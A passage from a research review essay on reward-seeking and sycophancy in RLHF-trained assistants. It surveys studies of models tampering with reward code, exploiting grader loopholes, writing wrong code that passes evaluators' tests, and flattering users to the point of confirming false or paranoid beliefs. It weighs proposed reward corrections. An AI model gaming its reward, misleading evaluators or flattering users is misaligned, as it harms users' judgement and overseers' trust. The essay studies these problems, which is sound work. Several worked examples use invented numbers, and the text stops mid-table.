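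*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* gives a clue about which kind of training is responsible. It measured how often the model's outputs mention that it is being evaluated. The rate was about 1% during pretraining, rose substantially with supervised fine-tuning, collapsed after DPO, the closest of these stages to training on human approval, and rose again with RLVR. But detecting a test is different from trying to pass it, and a model may also learn from preferred answers not to mention the test.

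### Models trained to exploit their reward

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a model that caters to the biases of reward models. They used invented documents to teach it which answers reward models score highly, and trained it to exploit those biases. Højmark and colleagues note that the model generalised from the beliefs it had acquired and acted on them. This is closer to an approval-seeking chat assistant than the o3 experiments are, because the biases belonged to the kind of network that scores chat answers. The experiment shows that a language model can have such an aim, but not how often ordinary RLHF produces one, since the researchers trained the model to have it.

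Reward tampering, in which a model alters the process that produces its score, would be more direct evidence of wanting reward. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained models on a series of tasks that could be gamed, first through flattery and then in more sophisticated ways. They then gave the models a chance to rewrite the code that calculated their reward. Some did, but Turner stresses that this was rare, with 8 cases in about 33,000. A model that cared mainly about its reward, and understood what the code did, would presumably have done so far more often. The result shows that a tendency to flatter can, very occasionally, extend to tampering.

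Models exploit flaws much more readily when training rewards them for it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with hidden loopholes, one involving reward tampering, and reports that models often learned to use the loopholes. This could be a habit of repeating what worked before, since using the loopholes earned the reward. The contrastive experiment is better evidence of reward-seeking because training had never rewarded the models for changing coding style to suit an invented grader.

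### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Reasoning about reward could spread because it is useful on so many tasks. *Physics of RL* explores this with a model in which every attempt at a task either includes reasoning about reward or doesn't. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that do, and let $s_R$ and $s_L$ be the average scores with and without such reasoning. The average reward is $p\,s_R + (1-p)\,s_L$. If training follows the gradient of this average, it changes the log-odds of reasoning about reward at a rate proportional to

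$$p\,(1-p)\,(s_R - s_L)$$

Each approach's score improves faster the more often the model uses that approach. Reasoning about reward may score better at first, but the model rarely does it, so it gets little practice, while ordinary habits get practice on nearly every attempt. If the habits catch up before $p$ has grown much, the difference in scores disappears and so does the pressure to reason about reward. Reasoning about reward can also become the main approach without an early advantage, if the model gets better at it quickly enough.

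Suppose reasoning about reward scores 0.8 and ordinary habits score 0.5. If the model reasons about reward in 1% of attempts, the expression gives a push of 0.003 towards that reasoning. If it does so in 0.1% of attempts, the push is ten times weaker, so ordinary habits have much longer to catch up in score.

Training on a variety of tasks can make up for a low starting probability of reward-seeking, because every task has a grader but few tasks share the same shortcuts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenth of the push towards reward-seeking from each task carries over to every other task. The push on each task is then about 51 times as strong with 500 tasks as with one, and about 501 times as strong with 5,000. If ordinary habits carry over less, ten times the variety roughly offsets a starting probability ten times lower. Simulations in *Physics of RL* show a similar trade-off.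 On a plot with logarithmic scales, a nearly straight line separates the runs that end in reward-seeking from those that don't.

The essay describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. For instance, it assumes that improving at a task through ordinary habits doesn't improve the model's performance when it reasons about reward, though one would expect the same skill to help in both cases. One reader objected that arithmetic also works across many tasks and isn't reward-seeking, so an argument from generality supports many useful skills, not only reward-seeking. Another argued that if reasoning about reward only works when the model is also skilled at the task, the network might do better to devote its capacity to that skill.

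*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) aims to replace such arguments with measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common, and the team checked it across several training pipelines and models.

In *Physics of RL*, adding tasks also adds training, but variety could favour reward-seeking even if total training stayed the same. If 100,000 attempts were split evenly, ten tasks would get 10,000 each and a thousand tasks would get 100 each. A habit that works on only one task would then have far fewer attempts in which to develop, while a strategy that works on every task, such as reward-seeking, would still get practice from all 100,000.

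The grader gap grew in o3, as we would expect if varied training favours reward-seeking, but nobody compared that run with a less varied one, so we can't tell whether the variety caused the growth. Companies usually train the same network on code, mathematics and conversation. If reward-seeking carries over between tasks, an assistant could learn it from tests of its code and then use it with people, trying to work out what a rater would approve of.

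### How Turner's predictions have fared

Turner predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a model that would rather get reward without doing the task than do the task without getting reward, though developers could probably create one on purpose. The models that Marks and colleagues and Højmark and colleagues built to please particular parties support the second claim. So far, the rarity of tampering and the null result on OLMo 3 also support Turner's view.

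The late o3 checkpoint counts against the broader expectation that reward shapes a model's decisions without the model taking it into account. OpenAI didn't set out to make it follow its grader, yet its decisions came to depend heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. This doesn't refute the prediction itself. Reward-seeking, as Højmark and colleagues use the term, needn't mean wanting approval for its own sake, and their o3 checkpoints earned approval by writing code and finishing tasks, without ever having to choose between the task and the score.

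A direct test of Turner's prediction would let a model choose between finishing the user's work and receiving no score, or leaving the work undone and having full marks recorded. The researchers would need to make the offer believable, perhaps with the same kind of documents, and check that the model didn't mistake it for an instruction.

### The missing test on chat assistants

The most useful experiment on why assistants please users would apply the contrastive method to a chat model just before and just after RLHF. At each stage, one copy would learn that raters reward agreement with users' claims while users want to be corrected, and the other would learn that raters reward correction while users want agreement. Both would then answer questions containing myths that the model corrects when asked neutrally.

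The table gives invented results for three kinds of assistant. The gap is the difference in log-odds between the two copies.

| Model | Agrees, believing raters reward agreement and users want correction | Agrees, believing raters reward correction and users want agreement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 35% | 30% | 0.2 |
| After RLHF, if it seeks raters' approval | 60% | 20% | 1.8 |
| After RLHF, if it has a habit of agreeing | 55% | 50% | 0.2 |
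| After RLHF, if it follows what users want | 15% | 45% | −1.5 |

The assistant with the habit is much more sycophantic than it was before RLHF, but its gap hasn't changed. An ordinary sycophancy test couldn't distinguish it from the approval-seeker. The assistant that follows users' wishes would also flatter people who wanted flattery, but it would stop once it learned that they didn't want it, whatever its raters thought.

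Some models might refuse to endorse a falsehood whatever they believe is rewarded, so the researchers should also test harmless choices, such as whether to use bullet points or paragraphs. The researchers would need chat models with known aims as controls, especially one trained to please users, because the method had trouble identifying that aim in gpt-oss-120b. Repeating the test on the released assistant would show whether safety training removes any gap that RLHF creates.

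An assistant trained on thumbs-up clicks would need different documents, because its raters are its users. The conflict would have to be between what these users give a thumbs-up to in the moment and what they later say they wanted.

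## Does winning users' approval serve them?

Winning users' approval serves them only up to a point, because people approve of flattery as well as useful advice, and a rating doesn't distinguish between them. In experiments, flattering answers made people surer that they were right and less willing to apologise, yet people rated those answers more highly than critical ones. There is much less evidence about what people do afterwards, and very little about the effects of using an assistant for months.

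### Answers that look right

Researchers can check whether approval rises along with accuracy when a question has a known answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared people's verdicts on a model's answers with the correct verdicts, before and after RLHF. After training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems. The trained model wrote partly incorrect programs that still passed every test its evaluators designed. Its programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for.

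Suppose a model gets 50 questions in 100 right both before and after training, and people accept 45 of those right answers each time. If they accept 20 of the wrong answers before training and 30 afterwards, approval rises from 65% to 75% while accuracy stays the same. A developer who looked only at approval would conclude that the model had improved. (The numbers are invented.)

The finding has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the original code that made the training unrealistic and easy to game. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they did not find the effect. They call their evidence "not comprehensive" because they reran only that experiment. The original programming experiment also had little to do with human approval, because its reward came from running the two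 easiest tests for each problem, so it's better evidence of what happens when a model trains against a weak test.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect evaluator rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, RLHF also made four kinds of misleading language more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements. This is another case in which satisfaction rose while something that matters to users got worse. It isn't a replication, though, because misleading language is different from a wrong answer that passes inspection. It remains plausible that RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing, but the direct evidence is weak.

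### How often assistants side with the user

Many people ask for advice on questions whose answers nobody can look up, such as whether they were wrong to leave a brother off a guest list. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "social sycophancy" for excessive affirmation of users themselves, including their actions and self-image. It can occur even when the assistant contradicts the user, for example by telling someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them.

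They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen on three sets of prompts:

- **General advice:** 3,027 open-ended questions, each with a reply from a Reddit user or a professional columnist.
- **Disputes:** 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was at fault. The researchers chose posts where the verdict went against the writer. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.
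- **Harmful actions:** 6,560 statements about things like lying, breaking the law or hurting someone. One writer considered pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. The models endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that took a clear side.

The paper reports that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than people did, which is roughly a difference in percentage points rather than a ratio. On the general advice questions, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of the replies that took a clear side. A 49% relative increase would raise that to 58%, but the models averaged 87%, with individual rates from 77% to 94%, according to the paper's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). The models were therefore about 48 points above people, or 2.2 times as likely to endorse the user. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* also describes the published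 chart as showing the models 38 to 55 points above the human baseline.

These rates also leave out 57–86% of each model's replies and 68% of people's. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort replies into explicit endorsement, explicit disapproval, implicit endorsement and neutral, but counted only the explicit ones because human annotators often disagreed about the rest. The next table uses the preprint's counts but includes every reply.

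| Who replied | Explicitly endorsed the user | Explicitly disapproved | Neither | Endorsement rate among explicit replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 3% | 86% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28% | 7% | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% | 91% |

Some models endorsed users far more often than people did, while others did so slightly more or slightly less often. People told users they were wrong in about one reply in five, but none of the 11 models did so in more than about one in 14. Much of the measured sycophancy is therefore a lack of criticism, which is harder for users to notice than lavish praise.

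The result on disputes also needs caution, because the human figure is zero only because the researchers picked posts whose writers had lost the vote. A model choosing sides at random would have sided with half of those writers. The models clearly excuse a lot of behaviour that Reddit users condemn, but this might be because the writer is the one asking or because they are more lenient with everybody. Giving the models the other person's account of the same dispute would help to distinguish these explanations.

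### Whether Reddit is a fair comparison

Meng (2026), in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, accepts the main findings but questions the comparison with people. According to the extracts in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng objects that highly rated online comments and expert replies may not reflect how people talk in real life, where they often flatter each other too. Cheng and colleagues reply that the right comparison depends on the role people expect an assistant to play, such as adviser, editor or neutral outsider. They chose outsiders with no stake in the dispute as their comparison, and got similar results when they used crowdworkers' judgements instead of Reddit's.

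In a later paper, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) also criticise the Reddit comparison, because people go to such forums expecting an argument. In their experiment, some participants discussed a decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 and others did so with another participant. Both kinds of adviser received similar instructions. The AI affirmed what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 47%. The gap therefore doesn't come only from Reddit's bluntness, and it persisted in a newer model than any that Cheng and colleagues tested.

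### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes posted on Reddit, where users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In one, a man tells his parents at a family Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read a reply that said either that they were in the wrong or that they were not. Study 2a also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and study 2b varied whether the researchers said a person or an AI had written it.

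In study 3, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified. Afterwards, participants in all three studies rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

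| Effect of the flattering reply, in points on a seven-point scale | Study 2a: imagined, style varied (804 people) | Study 2b: imagined, source varied (801 people) | Study 3: real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
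| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the three studies, people who got the flattering replies felt 62%, 43% and 25% more in the right, and were 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to make amends. The effects were smallest in study 3, the most realistic. People presumably know more about their own quarrels than they could learn from a four-paragraph story, so a reply changes their minds less.

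Participants also trusted the flattering model more. In studies 2a and 3, they rated its competence 6–8% higher and its moral integrity 6–9% higher than the critical model's. Participants described the two models as objective or fair about equally often. In study 2b, replies had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective.

Two obvious remedies made little difference. People were just as convinced that they were right after a reply in a machine-like tone as after a warm one. Those who believed that an AI had written the reply trusted it less and rated it lower, but the reply affected their judgement just as much.

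One likely reason is that the flattering model seldom mentioned the other person, so users had little to weigh against their own reasons. In study 3, it raised the other person's possible point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the critical model did.

No group in the experiments received a neutral reply or no reply at all, so it is unclear how much of the difference between groups came from flattery and how much from criticism. In study 3, people rated themselves at about 4.2 on the scale after talking to the critical model and about 5.2 after talking to the flattering one. If they would have said 5.0 without any advice, flattery raised the rating by only 0.2 and criticism lowered it by 0.8, but if they would have said 4.2, flattery accounts for the whole difference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and explain that people often took "neutral" replies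 as approval.

It's also unclear whether the critical model in study 3 was right. The researchers asked for conflicts in which reasonable people could take either side, then assigned the model's verdict at random. Some participants who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The harm is clearer in studies 2a and 2b, where a crowd had already judged the behaviour.

This work also does not show that training made the assistants flattering. The survey of 11 models compared finished products with people, not with the same models before RLHF, and in the experiments the researchers used instructions to make GPT-4o flattering or critical. Meng's letter says the study established a causal link between "model alignment strategies" and what people do, but the study shows only that a flattering answer affects a person's judgement. To check that such answers are realistic,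 the researchers gave the participants' conversations to ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5. Both endorsed users at rates much closer to the flattering model's than to the critical one's.

### From intentions to actions

Saying that one would apologise is easier than apologising. Cheng and colleagues collected one measure closer to behaviour by asking participants to write a message to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. But the conflicts were imaginary, and nobody sent the messages.

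In a study by Maier and colleagues, participants entered a lottery for £97 and made a real decision about how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with an AI, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more on each measure. They also noticed that the AI tended to agree with them, and the more an adviser agreed, the less manipulative they found that adviser.

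The differences in their donations, however, were not statistically significant. People who talked to the AI gave £25.80 on average, those who talked to a person gave £28.30 and those who talked to nobody gave £30.40. A meaningful effect is still possible, since the results are compatible with the AI lowering donations by as much as £10 or raising them by about £1.

This is more compatible with Cheng and colleagues' findings than it seems. Their participants heard either approval or condemnation, whereas hardly any of Maier and colleagues' participants heard condemnation, since the AI never openly challenged anyone's plan and human advisers did so in only 3% of conversations. Approving what a person already means to do will often not change their decision. Any harm would come from missing the objection that a better adviser would have raised, and an experiment can detect that only if some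 participants hear the objection.

The AI adapted its suggestions considerably to the people it was talking to. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested giving £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. A user might reasonably want an adviser to consider their circumstances, but someone who took the AI's suggestion for an independent opinion would have been getting advice based partly on their own views.

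### Signs of reliance in real conversations

An assistant might give good answers and still leave people less able to manage without it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this and related problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They searched for three risks: that a user would come to believe something false, let the assistant decide what is right or wrong, or hand over decisions and personal messages that ought to reflect the user's own values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated these risks in the rest from "none" to "severe".

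| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe risk of handing over moral judgements | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe risk of handing over decisions and actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe vulnerability in the user | About 1 in 300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
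| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

The classifier found a moderate or severe risk in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations. The overall average therefore understates the risk for someone who mainly talks to Claude about their marriage.

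False beliefs came most often from sycophantic agreement, not invented facts. In the worst cases, users asked whether they were right to suspect that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". These users then built further suspicions on each reply. Other users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written at their request and soon regretted it; a typical reaction was "It wasn't me".

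In the most reliant conversations, people consulted Claude before nearly everything they did, even asking whether to shower or eat first. Most of the moderately or severely reliant users had some other support, but around a quarter had none left or had rejected it. The more reliant the user seemed, the more often the classifier also found one of the three risks. This is a correlation, and causation may run either way, since people already struggling have more reason to rely on an assistant.

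The researchers couldn't follow users from one conversation to the next, so it is uncertain how many people this affects. If everyone had 200 conversations a year and the severe risk of false beliefs occurred at random, about 14% of users would encounter it at least once a year. If it always affected the same people, in every conversation they had, the figure would be below 0.1%. The true figure is probably well below 14%, since such conversations tend to come from people in particular kinds of trouble.

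### High ratings now, regret later

Sharma, McCain and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This suggests that users tended not to find these conversations unpleasant or see the danger in them.

The share of thumbs-up was substantially below average, however, in conversations where a user seemed to have acted on the advice or adopted the assistant's moral judgement. The classifier identified many of these cases from expressions of regret, so low ratings are to be expected. The comparison therefore doesn't show that approval turns to regret once people live with the consequences, or how often people act on such advice and remain satisfied.

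Conversations in which users had adopted a false belief still got better ratings than average. Most of these users continued to express the belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. Asking for ratings later could reveal when users regret sending a message, but it would help much less when they never discover that what they believe is false.

The ratings are also limited evidence because users choose which conversations to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The risky conversations may have been better in other ways, for instance because the user was telling a long story and felt heard.

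The team then tested whether a reward model would pass this preference on to an assistant. They wrote 360 prompts that invited risky answers, drew 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used a reward model to select the best. Anthropic had trained that reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of selected answers that were risky, so the reward model didn't show the tendency found in users' raw ratings, but it didn't correct it either. If 40% of the answers to a prompt were risky, a reward model that always ranked safer answers higher would select a risky one from four only if all four were risky, which would happen less than 3% of the time. If its rankings were unrelated to risk, it would select a risky one 40% of the time.

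The prompts were artificial, and the grader that labelled answers as risky was inconsistent. It sometimes labelled identical advice differently because one answer included "but you know best".

### Months of use

Conversations that are harmless individually might do harm when they become a habit, and a single-session experiment would miss that. The share of rated Claude conversations with moderate or severe risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma, McCain and colleagues can't say why. New models came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started leaving ratings. As models make fewer basic mistakes, complaints about those mistakes also make up less of the feedback, which makes other kinds of conversation look more common.

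Randomised trials are better suited to the question. Researchers at OpenAI and MIT ran one in 2025 on ChatGPT and emotional well-being. Two others, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, studied sustained use. According to Sharma, McCain and colleagues, neither found a discernible long-term benefit to people's psychological or social well-being. Yet Luettgau and colleagues report in their title that people "readily follow personal advice from AI". This suggests that people's readiness to take an assistant's advice is a poor measure of how much the advice helps them, though the lack of a discernible benefit doesn't show that it harms them.

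### When support and reliance are reasonable

Someone who has just lost a parent may want comfort rather than an assessment of how they handled the funeral. A nervous student on the morning of an exam has little use for a list of weak points. In such cases, approval may be a good sign that the assistant has understood what the person needs. Meng warns that a less sycophantic assistant may seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use, and people who stop using it lose its good advice.

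People other than the user also tend to rate AI advice highly. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters made more than 1,200 assessments of replies to 50 real requests for advice on Reddit, and they preferred GPT-4o's and GPT-5's replies to highly rated human comments on every measure. The gap widened when the researchers asked them to think about long-term benefit. Flattery of the reader can't easily explain this result, because the raters had no feelings at stake. But they were predicting what would help, and nobody checked whether it did.

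Reliance can be sensible too. Sharma, McCain and colleagues point out that people who use satellite navigation lose the ability to steer by the stars, but few are worse off for it. Patients defer to doctors, and children defer to parents. On this view, dependence becomes a problem when it leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their own values. The researchers also acknowledge that high ratings for risky conversations may reflect a lasting wish to defer, in which case users are getting what they want.

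This is a good argument against treating all agreement or all dependence as harm, but it works less well for the cases Cheng and colleagues studied. A person who asks whether they were in the wrong is asking for a judgement, and many participants believed they had received an objective one. Deferring to a doctor is reasonable because the doctor will sometimes say no. A doctor who agreed with nearly every patient might be just as comforting, but patients would learn almost nothing from the agreement.

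As an invented example, suppose half of the people who ask an assistant whether they behaved well did behave well. If one assistant approves of 90% of them and 30% of the others, 75% of the people it approves of deserve it. If a second assistant approves of 95% and 85%, the figure drops to 53%, barely above the 50% that users could have assumed without asking. The second assistant would probably get more thumbs-up because it approves of more people.

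### From users' preferences to the next model

Cheng and colleagues worry that these effects reinforce each other. Users prefer flattering answers and return to the assistant that gives them, developers keep whatever brings users back, and training on users' reactions makes the next model more flattering. The evidence is much stronger for some of these links than for others.

| Link | What researchers have measured | What is missing |
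|---|---|---|
| Flattery raises ratings | Cheng and colleagues found this in three experiments | A comparison with neutral replies |
| Higher ratings bring people back | People say that they would return, and Meta found that users who gave more hearts stayed longer | An experiment on whether flattery itself keeps people |
| Developers choose what users like | Individual cases, such as OpenAI's release of the GPT-4o update after a good A/B test | Systematic evidence across companies |
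| Training on reactions makes models more flattering | Meta's assistant became warmer, and simulated users taught a model to endorse harmful plans | A controlled test of sycophancy with real users' ratings |
| Flattering models make users want more flattery | Nothing direct | A trial lasting months |

The third link is the hardest to study from outside, because companies rarely explain why they prefer one version of a model. The Decoder reports that, according to former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin, developers used RLHF to make a model sycophantic on purpose after users reacted badly to its honest assessments of their personalities. If that account is right, users' dislike of criticism can lead developers to change a model deliberately, even if the training data includes no thumbs-up ratings.

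Even if every link in the loop exists, agreement with users needn't grow indefinitely. Suppose a change in training makes agreement 10 percentage points more common, and users' reactions lead the developer to add 5 more points in the next version, 2.5 in the one after, and so on, halving each time. The total rise approaches 10/(1 − 0.5), or 20 points. If each version added as much as the one before, agreement would keep growing until something else limited it. Nobody has measured the ratio of each increase to the previous one, and it may differ between companies.

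Companies also face pressure to reduce flattery. Users who discover that an assistant misled them may leave, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may stop preferring flattery once they can recognise it, as they do with an insincere friend. OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o update shows that embarrassment can also make a company act quickly. These pressures work best against flattery that people notice, and do little about an assistant that stays polite, sounds balanced and almost never tells anyone they are wrong.

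## Can a different reward close the gap?

Changing the reward can make an assistant less sycophantic, but most of the evidence comes from small tests, and some fixes have moved the problem elsewhere. Developers can adjust the score, have people judge answers later, replace the human judges, or reward traits such as truthfulness directly. They can also withhold a model that flatters too much.

### The smallest penalty on agreement

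Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting an amount λ from the score of every answer that agrees with a user's false belief. The average multiplier for agreeing answers then falls from $m_1$ to $m_1e^{-\beta\lambda}$, while the average for correcting answers stays at $m_0$. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by the ratio of these averages, so agreement stays at its starting rate when the ratio is 1:

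$$\frac{m_1\,e^{-\beta\lambda}}{m_0} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If $m_1$ is already smaller than $m_0$, training reduces agreement without help and the penalty is zero.

Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1 and every correcting answer scores 0.5. Then $m_1/m_0 = e^{0.5\beta}$, and the penalty is 0.5 at any β. If the base policy agrees 30% of the time, training at β = 2 without the penalty would raise that to 54%. Subtracting the penalty from agreeing answers makes both kinds score 0.5, so agreement stays at 30%.

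When scores vary within each group, the right penalty depends on β. Suppose all corrections score 1, 1% of agreeing answers score 5, and the other 99% score 0. No penalty is needed at β = 0.5, but a penalty of 1.7 is needed at β = 2, even though agreeing answers score much lower on average. A developer who increases the optimisation strength therefore has to recalculate the penalty.

This penalty is the smallest in the sense that it changes the rest of the model's behaviour least. The KL divergence between the corrected policy and the one that ordinary training would produce has two parts. The first depends on the total share of agreeing answers, and the second on the proportions of different answers within the agreeing and correcting groups. Subtracting the same amount from every agreeing answer doesn't change the proportions within either group, so the second part is zero. The first part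 is smallest when agreement falls only to its starting rate. If the reward model scores clear corrections above muddled ones, the assistant still learns to correct people clearly.

But an assistant that was sycophantic before training stays that way. A penalty of 1.5 in the first example would reduce agreement to about 5%, but it would also change the policy more. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues derive a single penalty that holds average agreement steady. Suppose two equally common prompts both start at 30% agreement, with β = 2 and a reward gap of 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. A shared penalty of about 0.6 keeps the average at 30%, but the model then agrees 49% of the time on the first prompt and 11% on the second.

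### Finding agreement to penalise

To apply the penalty, a developer needs to detect which user beliefs are false and which answers endorse them. Shapira and colleagues point out that an answer can endorse a belief through what it includes or leaves out, and that soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality. Training will push the model towards any kind of agreement that this detection misses.

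Suppose the base policy agrees openly 25% of the time, agrees softly 5% of the time ("there's a lot to that idea") and otherwise corrects the user. Agreement again scores 1 and correction 0.5, and the detector catches only open agreement. After training at β = 2 with a penalty of 0.5, open agreement falls to 23% but soft agreement rises to 13%, so total agreement rises from 30% to 36%. Judged by the detector alone, the training would seem to have reduced agreement. At β = 8, soft agreement makes up 74% of answers.

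Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their penalty in training. The closest experiment is in Papadatos and Freedman's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activations, using about 400 labelled examples. An early version penalised all agreement, so they added examples in which the user was right. They then subtracted the probe's output from the reward and picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 comments (best-of-N selection) on a poem that the user claimed to like or dislike.

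With UltraRM, a reward model trained on both human and AI preferences, choosing from more comments made the selected ones follow the user's opinion more closely. Adding the probe-based penalty reversed this trend, which is good evidence that reward models contain a usable signal of sycophancy. But Papadatos and Freedman didn't try reinforcement learning, which optimizes the reward more strongly than choosing the best of 32 answers does, and they warn that probes can be brittle.

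### Biases that persist or move

Reward models still need correcting. *One Bias After Another* tested five of them, and across all the question sets they favored a user's wrong answer 24–63% of the time. The model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard did so 31% of the time.

The team tried to remove several biases by finding the direction in the activations that carried each one and deleting it. For a direction $p$ of length 1, this replaces the activations $h$ with

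$$h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This worked fairly well for biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list. Removing the length direction reduced average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. It didn't work for sycophancy, because agreeing with a user who is wrong and agreeing with one who is right were too closely linked. Reducing harmful agreement also reduced helpful agreement or had other drawbacks.

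Some of the other biases also reward answers for sounding good. All five reward models scored a flatly stated wrong answer higher than the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front of it. A developer who removed only the preference for agreement would still train the assistant to sound more certain than it should.

Earlier attempts to fix reward models have also overcorrected. An older model in the study preferred long answers. Several newer models were trained on data chosen to prevent this, but they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

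In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show how correcting a reward can create a different problem in the trained assistant. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and subtracted points for length. Average answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. Hedging takes words, so a model penalised for length may drop its caveats, and reward models already score confident answers higher.

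The length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy in this experiment, but it could in others. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 14,375 model replies to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the writer were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore favour endorsement.

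A penalty on agreement could have side effects too. Agreement and praise seem to have separate directions inside a network, so an assistant might stop accepting false claims but praise the user more instead, though nobody has tested whether this happens.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias or went too far, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. This is because training produces new answers, which depend on the policy it started from. To check whether a correction worked, developers need to train or select against the corrected reward, then measure several biases in the results. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods and found that none had enough reported evidence to establish success by this standard.

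### Judging after the consequences

Raters may approve of bad advice because they can't see its consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing them a simulated outcome before they rate the advice, a method it calls hindsight simulation. Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it. If an assistant claims that two of them do, the shopper will be pleased and buy one. Ordinary feedback would collect the rating at this point, but with hindsight simulation, a language model first works out what the shopper would buy and whether it would have 8K resolution.

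The assistant can get a higher immediate rating by raising the shopper's hopes. It can't change the simulated television that way, because the simulator doesn't rely on the assistant's claims. The simulator may still be wrong, but the assistant gains nothing by describing the television falsely.

Liang and colleagues trained models this way for shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, supplied the ratings and simulated the outcomes. The researchers scored each shopping decision as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Paying £500 when a suitable product was available for £400 scored 0.8. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose but this score fell below zero. Both rose when the models were trained on hindsight ratings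 instead.

They then asked 200 people to shop with the help of one assistant or the other:

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
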